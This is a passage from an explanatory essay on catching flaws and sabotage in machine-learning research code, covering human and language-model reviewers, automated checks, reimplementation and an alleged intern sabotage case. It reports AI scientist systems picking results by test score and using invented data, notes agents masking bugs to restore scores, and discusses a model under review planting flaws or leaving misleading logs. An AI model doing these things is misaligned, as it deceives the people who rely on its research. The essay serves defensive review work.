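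Error seeding can also reveal reviewers who approve changes without reading them, even though it is a weak way to estimate unknown flaws. Such a reviewer will miss nearly all of the seeded errors, whatever kind they are. If a team seeds one easy error in every tenth change and a reviewer misses five in a row, the team knows that this person's approval means very little. The team must remove the seeded errors before anyone runs the experiment, because a forgotten one would spoil the result just as sabotage would.

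### Helping reviewers recognise a flaw

Looking more carefully is not enough if reviewers can't recognise the flaw. In the vacation code, 45 of the 52 reviewers who had missed the unchecked number still missed it when they knew the 145 lines contained a vulnerability.

Reviewers need to know what such a flaw looks like. Braz and colleagues suggest that security teachers use concrete attack scenarios, which seem easier to remember than general advice about what to check. The bank employee who found the log problem is a single example of this. A research group could teach with real cases, such as the civil-war data whose missing values were filled in using the outcome, or the fine-tuning library that averaged averages. Someone who has worked through the civil-war case should be quicker to check whether a program fills in missing values before or after it splits the data. The experiments described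 here did not test whether such training raises detection rates.

Another way to make up for missing knowledge is to give reviewers a list of suspected problems from an AI model. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers did 72 reviews of programs with planted quality problems. Those who started from a language model's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more low-severity problems than developers who worked without it, but no more high-severity ones.

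## How often language models catch flaws in research code

A language model can read 2,000 lines of code in minutes, so a team can have models read the code many more times than people could. The benefit depends on $d$, the chance that the reader recognises a flaw, just as it does with human reviewers.

Researchers have measured three abilities that are easy to confuse. To find a flaw, a model must identify it without a hint about where it is. To repair one, it must change the code so that it works correctly, usually after being told the code is broken. To judge a project, it must only decide whether the project contains a certain kind of mistake. Recent studies give figures of about 47% for finding, 95% for repairing a single bug and 80% for judging. The models received very different information, so these figures don't show that repairing flaws is easier than finding them.

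### Finding mismatches between papers and code

In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested 22 language models on finding places where a paper's code differs from what the paper describes. In one example, the paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. The code takes the maximum instead of the average, so a question with 3 correct answers out of 10 gets a confidence of 1 instead of 0.3. The program still runs normally.

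The real mismatches between papers and code came from two sources. The first was a set of 10,636 problem reports from 1,890 projects linked to papers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A small language model picked out 232 reports that seemed to describe a mismatch, and 59 of these remained after a manual check. The second source was 171 papers on attempts to reproduce other researchers' work, which gave another 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked every case against the paper and the code, and people settled the disagreements. This left 92 mismatches from 72 papers.

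The 92 mismatches are probably easier to find than a typical unknown one, because a person had already noticed each of them and cases that neither model could confirm were apparently excluded.

To get a larger sample, Baumgärtner and Gurevych had GPT-5 make small changes to the code of 204 papers, half of them from outside computer science. This produced 543 synthetic mismatches. The average change added about two lines and removed about three.

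Each model then received a paper and its code and had to list the mismatches. Another language model compared the lists with the known answers. The table shows the four models that found the most real mismatches.

| Model | Real mismatches found | Synthetic mismatches found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% |

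The best result on real cases is 43 out of 92 (47%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 57%, so the ranking of these four models is not very reliable. GPT-5's 70% is probably too high because GPT-5 wrote the synthetic changes.

### Precision and recall

The percentages in the table are recall, the share of existing flaws that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of a reviewer's reports that are correct. If the code has ten flaws and a model reports only one flaw, correctly, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%.

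To measure precision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked three models' reports on 20 papers. Many of the reports described real mismatches that nobody had recorded, which brought the total number of known mismatches to 129.

| Model | Reports | Correct reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 53 | 95% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 66 | 88% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 103 | 72 | 70% | 56% |

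The models that reported more flaws also found more real ones, but more of their reports were wrong. Most of the errors from GPT-OSS 20B, a small model that anyone can download, came from misunderstanding the code. GPT-5 made few errors, including wrong assumptions about what a library function does.

Recall was probably lower than the table indicates, because the 129 mismatches include only those that a person or one of these three models had found.

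Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider low recall the more serious problem. A person can discard a false report, but a missed mismatch leaves the team with false confidence. Missing a flaw matters even more in sabotage, where there may be only one to find.

Different models also found different mismatches. In the hand-checked sample, 76 appeared in only one model's reports, so a team would probably find more by running several models than by relying on one.

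### Why omitted details are hard to find

In a mismatch, the code omits a step that the paper describes, carries one out differently, or includes an important step that the paper never mentions. Across the real and synthetic cases combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 63% of the steps omitted from the code, 56% of the steps carried out differently, and 42% of the steps omitted from the paper.

If the code leaves out or changes a step described in the paper, the model can look for the problem by checking each statement in the paper against the code. If the code adds a step that the paper doesn't mention, the model has to go through the code and decide which of hundreds of unmentioned details matter. Most programs have many details that no paper would mention, such as file names and protections against dividing by zero. In one real case, the paper described two quantities as unrestricted, but the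 code applied an extra function that kept them between 0 and 1, in a line that looks normal unless the reader has the method in mind.

Half of the mismatches from reproduction papers were omissions of this kind, which helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 36% of the mismatches from those papers, compared with 60% of those from GitHub. A team can make mismatches easier to find by specifying, in more detail than a paper has room for, how the program should prepare the data, train and score.

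The models also did worse when the relevant code came late in a long prompt. GPT-5 found 78% of mismatches when all the relevant files were within the first 32,000 tokens and 51% when the last one came after 131,000. A team could have the model read the program one part at a time, but then the model might miss a flaw that depends on two parts, such as a processing step that comes before the data split.

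Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs, an important group of flaws in which the code is wrong regardless of what the paper describes. Their recall figures therefore don't cover errors like the lost gradients in DeepSpeed. The models in their study could also read the code but not run it.

### Repairing broken code

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents much more help. The agents could run programs, edit any file and try again, and they were told from the start that the code was broken.

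Wu and colleagues built 22 working programs for tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. An AI agent then inserted bugs into the code that loads data, trains the model or produces predictions. The researchers' software measured each bug's effect on the test score by applying it alone to the working program. They made four versions of every program, with 1, 5, 10 and roughly 50 bugs (23 to 60, depending on the program).

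An agent achieved a "full repair" if the program reached at least 99% of the original score and still used the parts that had contained bugs, and if a language model confirmed that the agent had fixed every bug. Of the 14 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest full-repair rates.

| | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, full repairs | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
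| Opus 5.5, share of bugs fixed | 95.5% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 54.9% |
| Sonnet 5.5, full repairs | 90.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5.5, share of bugs fixed | 90.9% | 77.3% | 84.1% | 86.3% |

The best full-repair rate falls from 95% to 9%, which looks like a collapse in ability. But a full repair gets harder with every additional bug, even if no single bug is harder to fix. If an agent fixes each bug with probability $p$, and the bugs are independent, its chance of fixing all $k$ of them is

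$$P = p^k$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $k = 50$, this is about 0.08, so an agent that fixes 95% of bugs would fully repair only about 8% of programs with 50 bugs.

Sonnet 5.5 fixed about as large a share of the bugs in the hardest programs, which had 50 bugs each, as in those with 10, but it didn't fully repair any of the hardest programs. With an 86.3% chance of fixing each bug, its chance of fixing all 50 would be less than 1 in 1,000.

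Multiplying the chances of fixing each bug explains only part of the drop in full repairs. If Opus 5.5 had kept its one-bug success rate, it would have fully repaired about 79% of the programs with 5 bugs, not 32%. Its success rate per bug fell to 83%, which would give full repairs in 39% of them. In the hardest programs it fixed only 55% of the bugs, so something besides the number of bugs also lowered its success rate. It still fully repaired 2 of those 22 programs, which would be practically impossible if it had an independent 55% chance of fixing each bug, so it must have done very well on a few programs and much worse on others.

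These rates are all imprecise because each agent had one attempt at each of 22 programs. The 95.5% rate is 21 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 100%, and the 9.1% rate is 2 successes, with an interval of roughly 1% to 29%.

### What the repair rates leave out

Wu and colleagues told the agents what score the working program should reach, which a team running a new experiment would not know. In one task, an agent had fixed seven of ten bugs and got an error of 0.4289 when it expected 0.4156. It concluded that the code still had bugs, kept looking and found the other three.

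The expected score can also mislead a model. In another task, a small model got a validation score of 0.804 instead of the 0.809 given in the task description. It treated the gap as the bug, adjusted an unrelated setting and stopped. The real bug, in a file the model never opened, added random noise to the program's final predictions.

That bug belongs to a group that every model fixed less often than bugs that lowered the validation score. The agents could see the validation score but not the final test score, and the bugs in this group spoiled only the test predictions, leaving the validation score unchanged. In one case, labels shifted by one position cut the test score to 0.017 while the validation score stayed at 0.953. Wu and colleagues call only these bugs "silent", a narrower use of the word than usual.

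A good score also did not prove that the bugs were fixed. In programs with 10 bugs, Opus 5.5 recovered the score in 64% of cases but fixed every bug in only 14%. It often compensated for the remaining bugs by improving another part of the program. That may satisfy someone who only wants good predictions, but it would introduce a new error into an experiment. If an agent restores a baseline's score by changing the model, the team no longer has the baseline it meant to test.

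The models had the most trouble with bugs that resembled honest mistakes. A language model rated each bug from 1 to 5 by how plausibly a competent engineer could have made it by accident, and a human expert who rated 30 of them agreed on 27. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs rated 4 or 5 and about 28% of the others. The realistic bugs were typically modelling choices that are wrong only for a particular data set. The unfavourable learning rate in SRFT's baseline was similar in that no line of the code was faulty.

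Every program in the test had at least one bug, so the results can't show how often the agents would have noticed a problem without a warning, or how often they would have made unnecessary repairs to correct code.

*Ekka* (2026) describes an agent that also starts from a known fault, but in real software. The agent looks for the causes of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. It diagnosed 17 such errors at an average cost of about $30 each, along with four new ones that the developers confirmed. At that price, a team can easily afford to have a model look for the cause of a suspicious result, but the team first needs some reason to distrust the result.

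### Newer models do much better

Wu and colleagues tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. When a program had one bug, Sonnet 4.6 (released in February 2026) fully repaired it 27% of the time, Sonnet 5 (June) 64% and Sonnet 5.5 (September) 91%. In the hardest programs, the three models fixed 6%, 49% and 86% of the bugs, respectively.

The newest model Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is about as old as Sonnet 4.6. Current models would probably find more than 46.7% of the real mismatches, though progress in repairing code with a known fault may not fully carry over to finding faults by reading code.

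### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer's success also depends on which documents they receive. Journals mostly judge research by the final paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much a model can tell from a paper alone. They used research by "AI scientist" systems, which plan experiments, write and run the code, and write the paper.

They first examined how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, behave. To detect leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so that a method without access to those labels could get only about 80% or 70% right. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in 4 of its 20 runs, because it had used only part of the supplied data or invented its own. This was sometimes missing from the finished papers.

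Both systems also chose which results to report partly by their test scores, a form of selective reporting that inflates the published score. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate results and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards.

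Luo and colleagues then used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check finished projects for four kinds of mistake. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half with the mistake and half without. They inserted a mistake by hand if the systems had rarely or never made it on their own, as with leakage and metric misuse. The model checked every project twice, once using only the paper and once using the paper, the code and the logs of each step.

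| Mistake | Paper alone: accuracy | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects flagged | With logs and code: accuracy | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |

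Accuracy here means the share of the 200 yes-or-no answers that were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Given only the paper, the model did no better than guessing at detecting leakage, and it flagged sound projects slightly more often than leaking ones. It caught 83% of the leaks when given the code and logs.

The papers lacked the information needed to catch the flaws. A paper that reports only the best of 30 runs leaves out the other 29, but the logs include them. Readers can check whether the test data stayed separate by reading the code, but not from the paper alone.

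A paper is still useful because a reviewer needs to know what the program was supposed to do as well as what it does. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave models the code without the paper, the average share of real mismatches found by their eight best models fell from 40% to 21%. Even the 21% may partly reflect descriptions of the method in the code's documentation, or models remembering the paper from their training.

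Human and model reviewers of an experiment should get the paper or plan, the complete code and the logs of every run, including runs the team discarded. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. They tested logs and code only together, so we can't tell from their figures how much each contributed.

Luo and colleagues' results probably also overstate how well their method would catch sabotage. When they inserted a leak by hand, they edited the logs to match, so the logs accurately recorded a flawed experiment. A saboteur might leave misleading logs. The researchers warn that their method may not work against deliberate misuse, or against mistakes that never appear in the logs. A team can reduce the risk of misleading logs by recording logs automatically in a place that the agent under review can't edit.

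The reviewer also needs the data, since some leaks are already in the file that a program loads, but models may not read data files very well. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) mentions a study by Bendinelli and colleagues in which AI agents found errors within a single row of a table but missed errors that spanned several rows. Duplicates in the training and test sets are errors that span several rows, as were the filled-in values in the civil-war data.

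### False alarms and their cost

When given the logs and code, Gemini 2.5 Flash also flagged 22% of the projects that had no leak. That false positive rate seems tolerable in the experiment, where half of the projects leak, but flaws are usually much rarer, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms.

Suppose a laboratory checks 1,000 projects and 100 of them have a leak. At these rates, the model correctly flags 83 projects and wrongly flags 198 of the 900 sound ones, so 30% of its 281 flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 projects have a leak, it flags about 226 projects, of which 8, or 4%, have one.

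The model is better at ruling out leaks than at confirming them, at least for leaks like those in the test. In the first case, the probability of a leak falls from 10% to about 2.4% when the model answers "no leak".

Other reviewers raise false alarms even more often. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer (2026) on statistical analysis scripts, in which language models detected nearly all of the planted flaws but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts. If one script in ten is flawed, a script flagged by such a model has roughly an 18% to 40% chance of being flawed. A detection rate near 100% means little without the false alarm rate, because a model that flagged every script would also detect every flaw.

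Some studies define the false alarm rate differently, as the share of a reviewer's reports that are wrong. This can make a reviewer look much better when the papers contain many flaws. In the hand-checked sample, only 12% of GPT-5's reports were wrong, but the papers had more than six mismatches each on average. GPT-5 still made 9 wrong reports on 20 papers, or about one for every two papers. If it made as many errors on flawless papers, all of its reports on those papers would be wrong.

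*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used this second measure on real papers without inserted errors. It covers reviews of papers, not code, but includes more recent models. Most systems had rates below 10%. Among systems from the large AI companies, the highest rate on machine-learning papers was 22.7%. GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to 15 machine-learning papers, and a panel judged 12 of the objections (9%) to be clearly false. A reader still had to work through almost nine objections per paper. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 objections, 9 of them false. This raised the false alarm rate to 13%, although there were fewer false alarms and about half as many objections to read.

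Leike's point that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out applies to correct reports. Dismissing a false report may take longer, because the reviewer has to understand the code well enough to be sure it is right.

Suppose each flag takes half an hour to check. With 100 leaks in 1,000 projects, the laboratory spends about 140 hours and finds up to 83 leaks, or 1.7 hours per leak. With 10 leaks, it spends about 113 hours and finds about 8, or 14 hours per leak. Having people read all the code would take far longer. If one careful reading of a project takes 10 hours and catches half of the leaks, the laboratory would need 10,000 hours to find 5 of the 10.

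More seriously, false alarms lead people to stop paying attention. In the Northeastern experiment, more than half of the developers who saw a correct warning ignored it. Someone who has learned that 96% of flags are wrong has even more reason to ignore the next one.

A team can get fewer false alarms by requiring two models to agree. If each catches 83% of leaks and flags 22% of sound projects, and their errors are independent, both will flag 69% of the leaking projects and about 5% of the sound ones. With 100 leaks in 1,000 projects, 61% of the joint flags are then correct instead of 30%, but the team misses 31 leaks instead of 17. If the team checks every project that at least one model flags, it misses only 3 leaks but gets about 350 false alarms. Both calculations are too optimistic if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

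## Checks that run or rebuild the experiment

The film-review team doesn't know the right answer for its main result, so reviewers have to judge the code by reading it. But other parts of the experiment do have known answers, which the team can check automatically. For example, a model trained on meaningless labels should do no better than guessing, and copies of the same weights on two processors should stay identical. Some checks take only a minute of computing, while the most demanding require writing the whole experiment again.

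### Searching the code for known mistakes

The tools that use the fewest resources search an experiment's code for a set list of mistakes without running it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang et al., 2022) proposes one for common types of data leakage. It traces how data moves through a program and can flag a step that learns from the data, such as scaling, if that step receives rows later used for testing. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites an accuracy of 92.9% for this tool, which covers three types of leakage, and a precision of 93% for a similar tool from 2024. Accuracy includes correct "no leak" answers, so the 92.9% is not the share of leaks the tool catches.

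Someone has to program every new rule in these detectors by hand. Samsonau's own tool, scicode-lint, uses questions instead. Large language models wrote 66 of them in advance, each about one mistake, and a small model on the user's own machine answers all 66 for each file. One question is whether the program calculated its scaling averages from the full data set, including the test part. Checking takes about one minute for a short file and two and a half for one with nearly 1,000 lines.

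| Code checked by scicode-lint | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 short programs with 148 planted bugs | 58% | 85% |
| Kaggle notebooks: leakage in data preparation | 65% | 100% |
| Kaggle notebooks: repeated use of the test set | 80% | 18% |
| Published research code, also used to improve the questions | 62% | not measured |
| Published research code from other papers | 54% | not measured |

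Only the Kaggle results are based on human labels, while a language model judged the others. The tool also missed overlap between training and test data in the notebooks, so it would probably not detect duplicate film reviews.

The tool was least accurate when flagging critical problems, such as data leakage. Only 5 of its 21 flags for them were correct in the research code used to improve the questions. It found at least one confirmed problem in 24 of 32 papers, but some of these problems, such as a slow loop or a model file that won't load on a computer without a graphics processor, could not have changed a result.

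A larger model would probably do better than this 8-billion-parameter one. But scicode-lint reads one file at a time, so it can't detect a leak that depends on two files. It also can't detect a leak that is already in the data. Samsonau tested it only on the 13% of files that contained a complete experiment.

### Tests with a known answer

One way to look for leaks is to remove everything the model could legitimately learn. The film-review team randomly shuffles its 10,000 labels among the reviews, so that the text no longer helps predict the label, and runs the whole program as usual. If half of the labels are positive, a sound program should classify about 50% of the 1,000 test reviews correctly, give or take 3 points. A score of 60% would mean that information about the test labels is reaching the model. The simulation with random genes used the same idea.

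Whether the test catches a bug depends on when the program shuffles the labels. Muchlinski and colleagues used the outcome to fill in missing values. If they had shuffled the outcomes first, the filled-in values would have reflected the shuffled outcomes, and the random forest would probably still have predicted them far too well. Wang loaded a file with the missing values already filled in. Shuffling the outcomes at that point would have broken their link to the filled-in values, and the program would have passed the test.

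The test misses other leaks in the data for the same reason. A column of hypertension drugs no longer matches the shuffled diagnoses. Two copies of a film review usually get separate random labels, so memorising one doesn't help with the other. But if the program makes the copies after the shuffle, they share a label and the test can catch them.

Shuffling labels takes one extra training run. It can't reveal a bug that lowers a score, because a broken model also gets 50% on random labels.

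Another common test checks whether the model can learn at all. The team trains the model on the same 32 reviews over and over. A network with millions of parameters can memorise 32 labels, so the loss should fall close to zero. If it doesn't, something such as a learning rate of zero is preventing the model from learning. TheDeepChecker, the tool in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), runs this test after checking the data and starting weights.

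Passing the single-batch test is much less informative than failing it. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) inserted 17 kinds of silent bugs into 103 working models, and training on a single batch exposed only 24% of the bugs, and 22% in 191 models of other types. Gwardys' tool, torchtest2, combines this test with 17 others that also need only one batch. One of these replaces a single example in the batch and checks that the model's outputs for the other examples stay the same. The table shows some of the results for the 103 models.

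| Inserted bug | Caught by training on one batch | Caught by torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of zero | 89% | 96% |
| Gradients that are not valid numbers | 98% | 96% |
| Gradients cut off halfway through the network | 0% | 96% |
| Half of the input never reaches the model | 8% | 96% |
| Examples in a batch mixed with each other | 0% | 65% |
| Starting weights ten times too large | 0% | 10% |

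A bug that cuts off the gradients halfway through a network can pass a test of whether the model can memorise one batch, because the layers after the break still learn and can memorise it without the earlier layers. The DeepSpeed bug that lost most of the gradients would probably have passed too, since a quarter of the gradient is enough to memorise a batch.

Torchtest2 caught 78% of the bugs in both groups of models, and a typical check took one second. It also flagged 11 of the 191 unmodified models. Some of these results were false alarms, but others revealed real faults. In the first group, the tool found a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in a popular library. The code passed information between images in the same batch, so its prediction for one image could depend on the others, and neither the loss nor the accuracy curve would show this.

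The 78% is weak evidence of how well the tool would do on experiment code as a whole, because Gwardys chose bugs in the parts that the tool examines. He also looked at two collections of real bugs, which contained 27 silent ones. Only six were in parts that the tool examines, and it flagged all five of those that he could reproduce. Most of the bugs outside those parts were in the training loop, the data preparation or the framework.

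### Watching a training run

A tool has to monitor the training itself to catch bugs in the training loop and the framework. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, which learns rules from healthy runs and reports when a new run breaks one.

The bug that motivated it occurred during the training of the language model BLOOM. The team had split most layers across several graphics processors, but each processor kept a full copy of some small layers. These copies should have stayed identical. The bug, which was in DeepSpeed, limited the size of the gradients on only one processor, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss looked normal, and the team didn't notice for ten days. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

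TrainCheck first records function calls and changes to the model and optimiser in working programs, such as official PyTorch examples. It then generates candidate rules from templates, such as that two values always match, and keeps those that fit the recordings. It also works out when each rule applies. For example, weights should match across processors only in layers that every processor keeps in full. In the reproduction of the BLOOM bug, TrainCheck reported a broken rule in the third training step, one step after the bug took effect.

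TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one training step. Alarms based on the loss, accuracy and similar curves caught 2. One of the missed errors made training stop too early because the program miscalculated the number of steps. The other left some weights out of the saved model. TrainCheck tracks only the model and the optimiser, since tracking every variable would slow training too much.

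TrainCheck also helped explain six unsolved bugs, three of which developers have since fixed. Users had already reported symptoms of these bugs, so this is better evidence that TrainCheck can find the cause of a known problem than that it can detect problems nobody suspects.

TrainCheck's rules describe what correct training programs have in common. They can't show whether a baseline had a suitable learning rate, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately exclude such choices. TrainCheck would also miss most data leaks, because a model that trains on leaked test reviews still trains normally.

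### Comparing with a trusted version

If a simpler version of a computation exists, a team can compare the original with it directly. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for training split across many processors. It gives the split program and a single-processor version the same starting weights and data, runs one training step in each, and compares the values inside the network.

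Even two correct programs don't give exactly the same values, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Splitting a computation across processors changes the order of the additions, and the differences can grow from layer to layer.

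TTrace therefore has to measure how large a harmless difference can be. It runs the trusted version twice, the second time with the input changed by about as much as rounding would change it. For each set of values it then calculates

$$\text{relative difference} = \frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the values from the two runs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the overall size of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. A much larger difference between the trusted and the split program points to a bug. In two examples that the developers plotted, the bug caused differences of about 100 times the basic rounding error, while rounding alone caused differences of about the same size as that error.

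TTrace locates the bug by giving matching parts of the two networks the same input. An error in one part then can't spread to the next, so only the faulty part gives a different output.

TTrace detected 14 silent bugs in Megatron-LM and a companion library. Eleven were known, and NVIDIA confirmed the three new ones. TTrace found one bug in 54 seconds, while the loss curves of the faulty and correct programs took 6 hours and 40 minutes to differ by 3%. But the trusted version that TTrace uses for comparison has to fit on one processor, so a team with a large model must test a smaller one. TTrace would also miss a bug that first appears after many steps if it compared only one step.

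Similar errors occur after training, in the software that runs the finished model to measure its score. An error in one such program, vLLM, cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places. A setting had restricted every layer to nearby text when it should have restricted only some. A safety evaluation that used such software would measure a model that wasn't running correctly.

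*Ekka*, the agent that diagnoses these errors for about $30 each, compares the faulty program with a slower, trusted one. Because the two programs organise the model differently, a language model first works out which parts correspond and writes code to line up their outputs. Ekka then calculates

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{tested}} - Y \rVert}{\lVert X_{\text{trusted}} - Y \rVert}$$

where both $X$ are outputs at the usual low precision and $Y$ is the trusted program's output at high precision. If the tested program differs from $Y$ only because of rounding, $R$ is close to 1. In the benchmark, 99% of correct parts stayed below about 1.4 and the faulty parts ranged from 3.1 to more than 1,000. Ekka had the faulty part among its top three suspects in 80% of single attempts. With five attempts per error, this rose to 88%. It is less suitable for errors that depend on the timing of requests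 or on damaged hardware, and it needs a trusted program for comparison.

A trusted version is also useful for the steps before and after training. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system at Amazon that checks each stage separately, from preparing the data to running the finished model, always against a reference that did not come from the code under test. For example, the data stage must produce the same tokens as the templates that the model's developer published.

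In tests of five models and three training frameworks, Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Comparisons with a reference were the first to find 29 of the silent ones. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the separate checks for stable training. In one run, the program swapped the rows and columns of some weights when loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell as usual, so the run passed those checks.

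Wen and colleagues also test some of the checks themselves by error seeding, with a program as the reviewer being tested. If a check's allowance for rounding could hide a fault, the system plants one in a copy of the data and accepts the check only if it catches the fault.

Some margins are narrow. For gradients, Plumbline allows differences of up to four times the normal noise. Correct runs reached 3.44 times the noise, and runs that failed because of a known defect started at 4.35 times, so a slightly weaker bug could pass. The comparison also can't detect a bug in the reference if the framework runs the same code. One of the five models had no suitable reference, so Plumbline returned no verdict on its layers.

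### Writing the experiment again

Most experiments have no trusted version, but a team can approximate one by asking other people, or another AI model, to write the code again from the experiment's plan and raw data, without seeing the original code. If both programs give the same result, a flaw planted in the first is unlikely to explain it, because the second author would have had to make the same mistake.

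Having a second author rebuild the experiment costs nearly as much as the original because they have to repeat most of the work. They save the time spent on design and failed ideas, but they still write the code for every step, fix their own bugs and pay for the training runs. At 100 lines an hour, writing the film-review program again takes about 20 hours, compared with 50 hours for five careful readings, but the team then has to explain every difference between the two programs.

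Many of these differences will be innocent. Samsonau cites experiments by Hatton in which independent programs for the same calculations agreed to six significant figures at first but only one by the end. A plan usually leaves out details such as how to treat an empty review, and each author fills them in differently. A mismatch therefore shows where to look for a flaw, but doesn't show that somebody planted one.

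Comparing only the final scores can miss a small flaw, because scores vary between seeds. Intermediate values have much less noise. If both programs follow the same splitting rule, they should put the same reviews into the test set. They should also calculate the same loss, apart from rounding, when given the same batch and weights. If the losses are 1.1 and 1.5, one run is enough to show a problem.

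The two programs should also share as little code as possible. Limozin and colleagues could trace the faulty fine-tuning baselines partly because verl did not use DeepSpeed. If both programs had used DeepSpeed, they would have produced the same wrong score.

### When independent authors make the same mistake

Programs that share no code can still fail on the same inputs. In a study published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 versions of a program, which students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Most versions were very reliable, but multiple versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

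This makes agreement between two programs weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 5% of programmers would mistakenly fill in missing values before splitting the data. If the second programmer is typical, there is a 5% chance that they repeat the first programmer's mistake and the comparison misses it. But if both learned from the same faulty tutorial, the chance could be 50%. Two programs with different errors will usually give different values, so a comparison is more likely to catch those errors.

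AI agents can write the second program in minutes. The usefulness of this check then depends partly on how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

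Multiple-choice questions are very different from a 2,000-line program, so the 60% can't be used as an estimate for rewritten experiments. The models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested often found different mismatches, which suggests that they tend to miss different things. If a team suspects the model that wrote the original, it should have a model from another developer do the rewrite. A copy of the same model could repeat an honest mistake and might also have the same reason to plant a flaw.

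### What all the versions share

A second program can't reveal an error in something it shares with the first. If both authors load the civil-war file whose missing values were filled in using the outcome, both will find that random forests perform best. To catch the error, the second author has to start from the original data, which sometimes only the first author has. The error can also be in the plan they both follow. If the plan specifies a column that reveals the answer, two correct programs will produce the same misleading result.

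A data formatting mistake can do more harm than a mathematical one. Wen and colleagues mention a project by Tran and Dang that compared the fine-tuning of a small language model in two independent sets of software. The fault that affected the model most was in the format of the training data. The comparison could expose it only because the second set prepared its own data.

The checks also miss questionable choices that the code carries out correctly, such as the low learning rate of SRFT's baseline. A pattern checker would find no known mistake in the line that sets the rate, the model could still memorise a batch, and the training would not break any general rule. Another team following the paper would use the same learning rate and get about the same weak score.

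A team can avoid this problem by giving the second author only the question and the raw data, and letting that author choose the features, the baseline and its settings. Somebody who tried several learning rates for SRFT's baseline might have found a better one. But this takes more work than following a plan, and the two experiments will differ in many reasonable choices, such as the learning rate. The teams may need further experiments to find out which choice caused a gap in the results.

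## Telling a planted flaw from an honest mistake

A team that finds a flaw knows what the code does wrong but usually not whether the author intended it. The size of the damage is a poor guide to intent, since the DeepSpeed bug that lowered a baseline by about 5 points was an honest mistake.

To judge how likely sabotage is, the team needs a rough idea of how often it happens and any other evidence about the case. Few cases of deliberate tampering with research computing are public. In one, a company accuses a former intern, who denies it. In another, the tampering was clearly deliberate, but nobody has proved who was behind it.

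### An intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July 2024 to interfere with a research project in its commercial technology team (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). In an internal notice, the company attributed the alleged tampering to his dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources, and accused him of disrupting the project's model training and wasting a lot of resources (Chen, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*).

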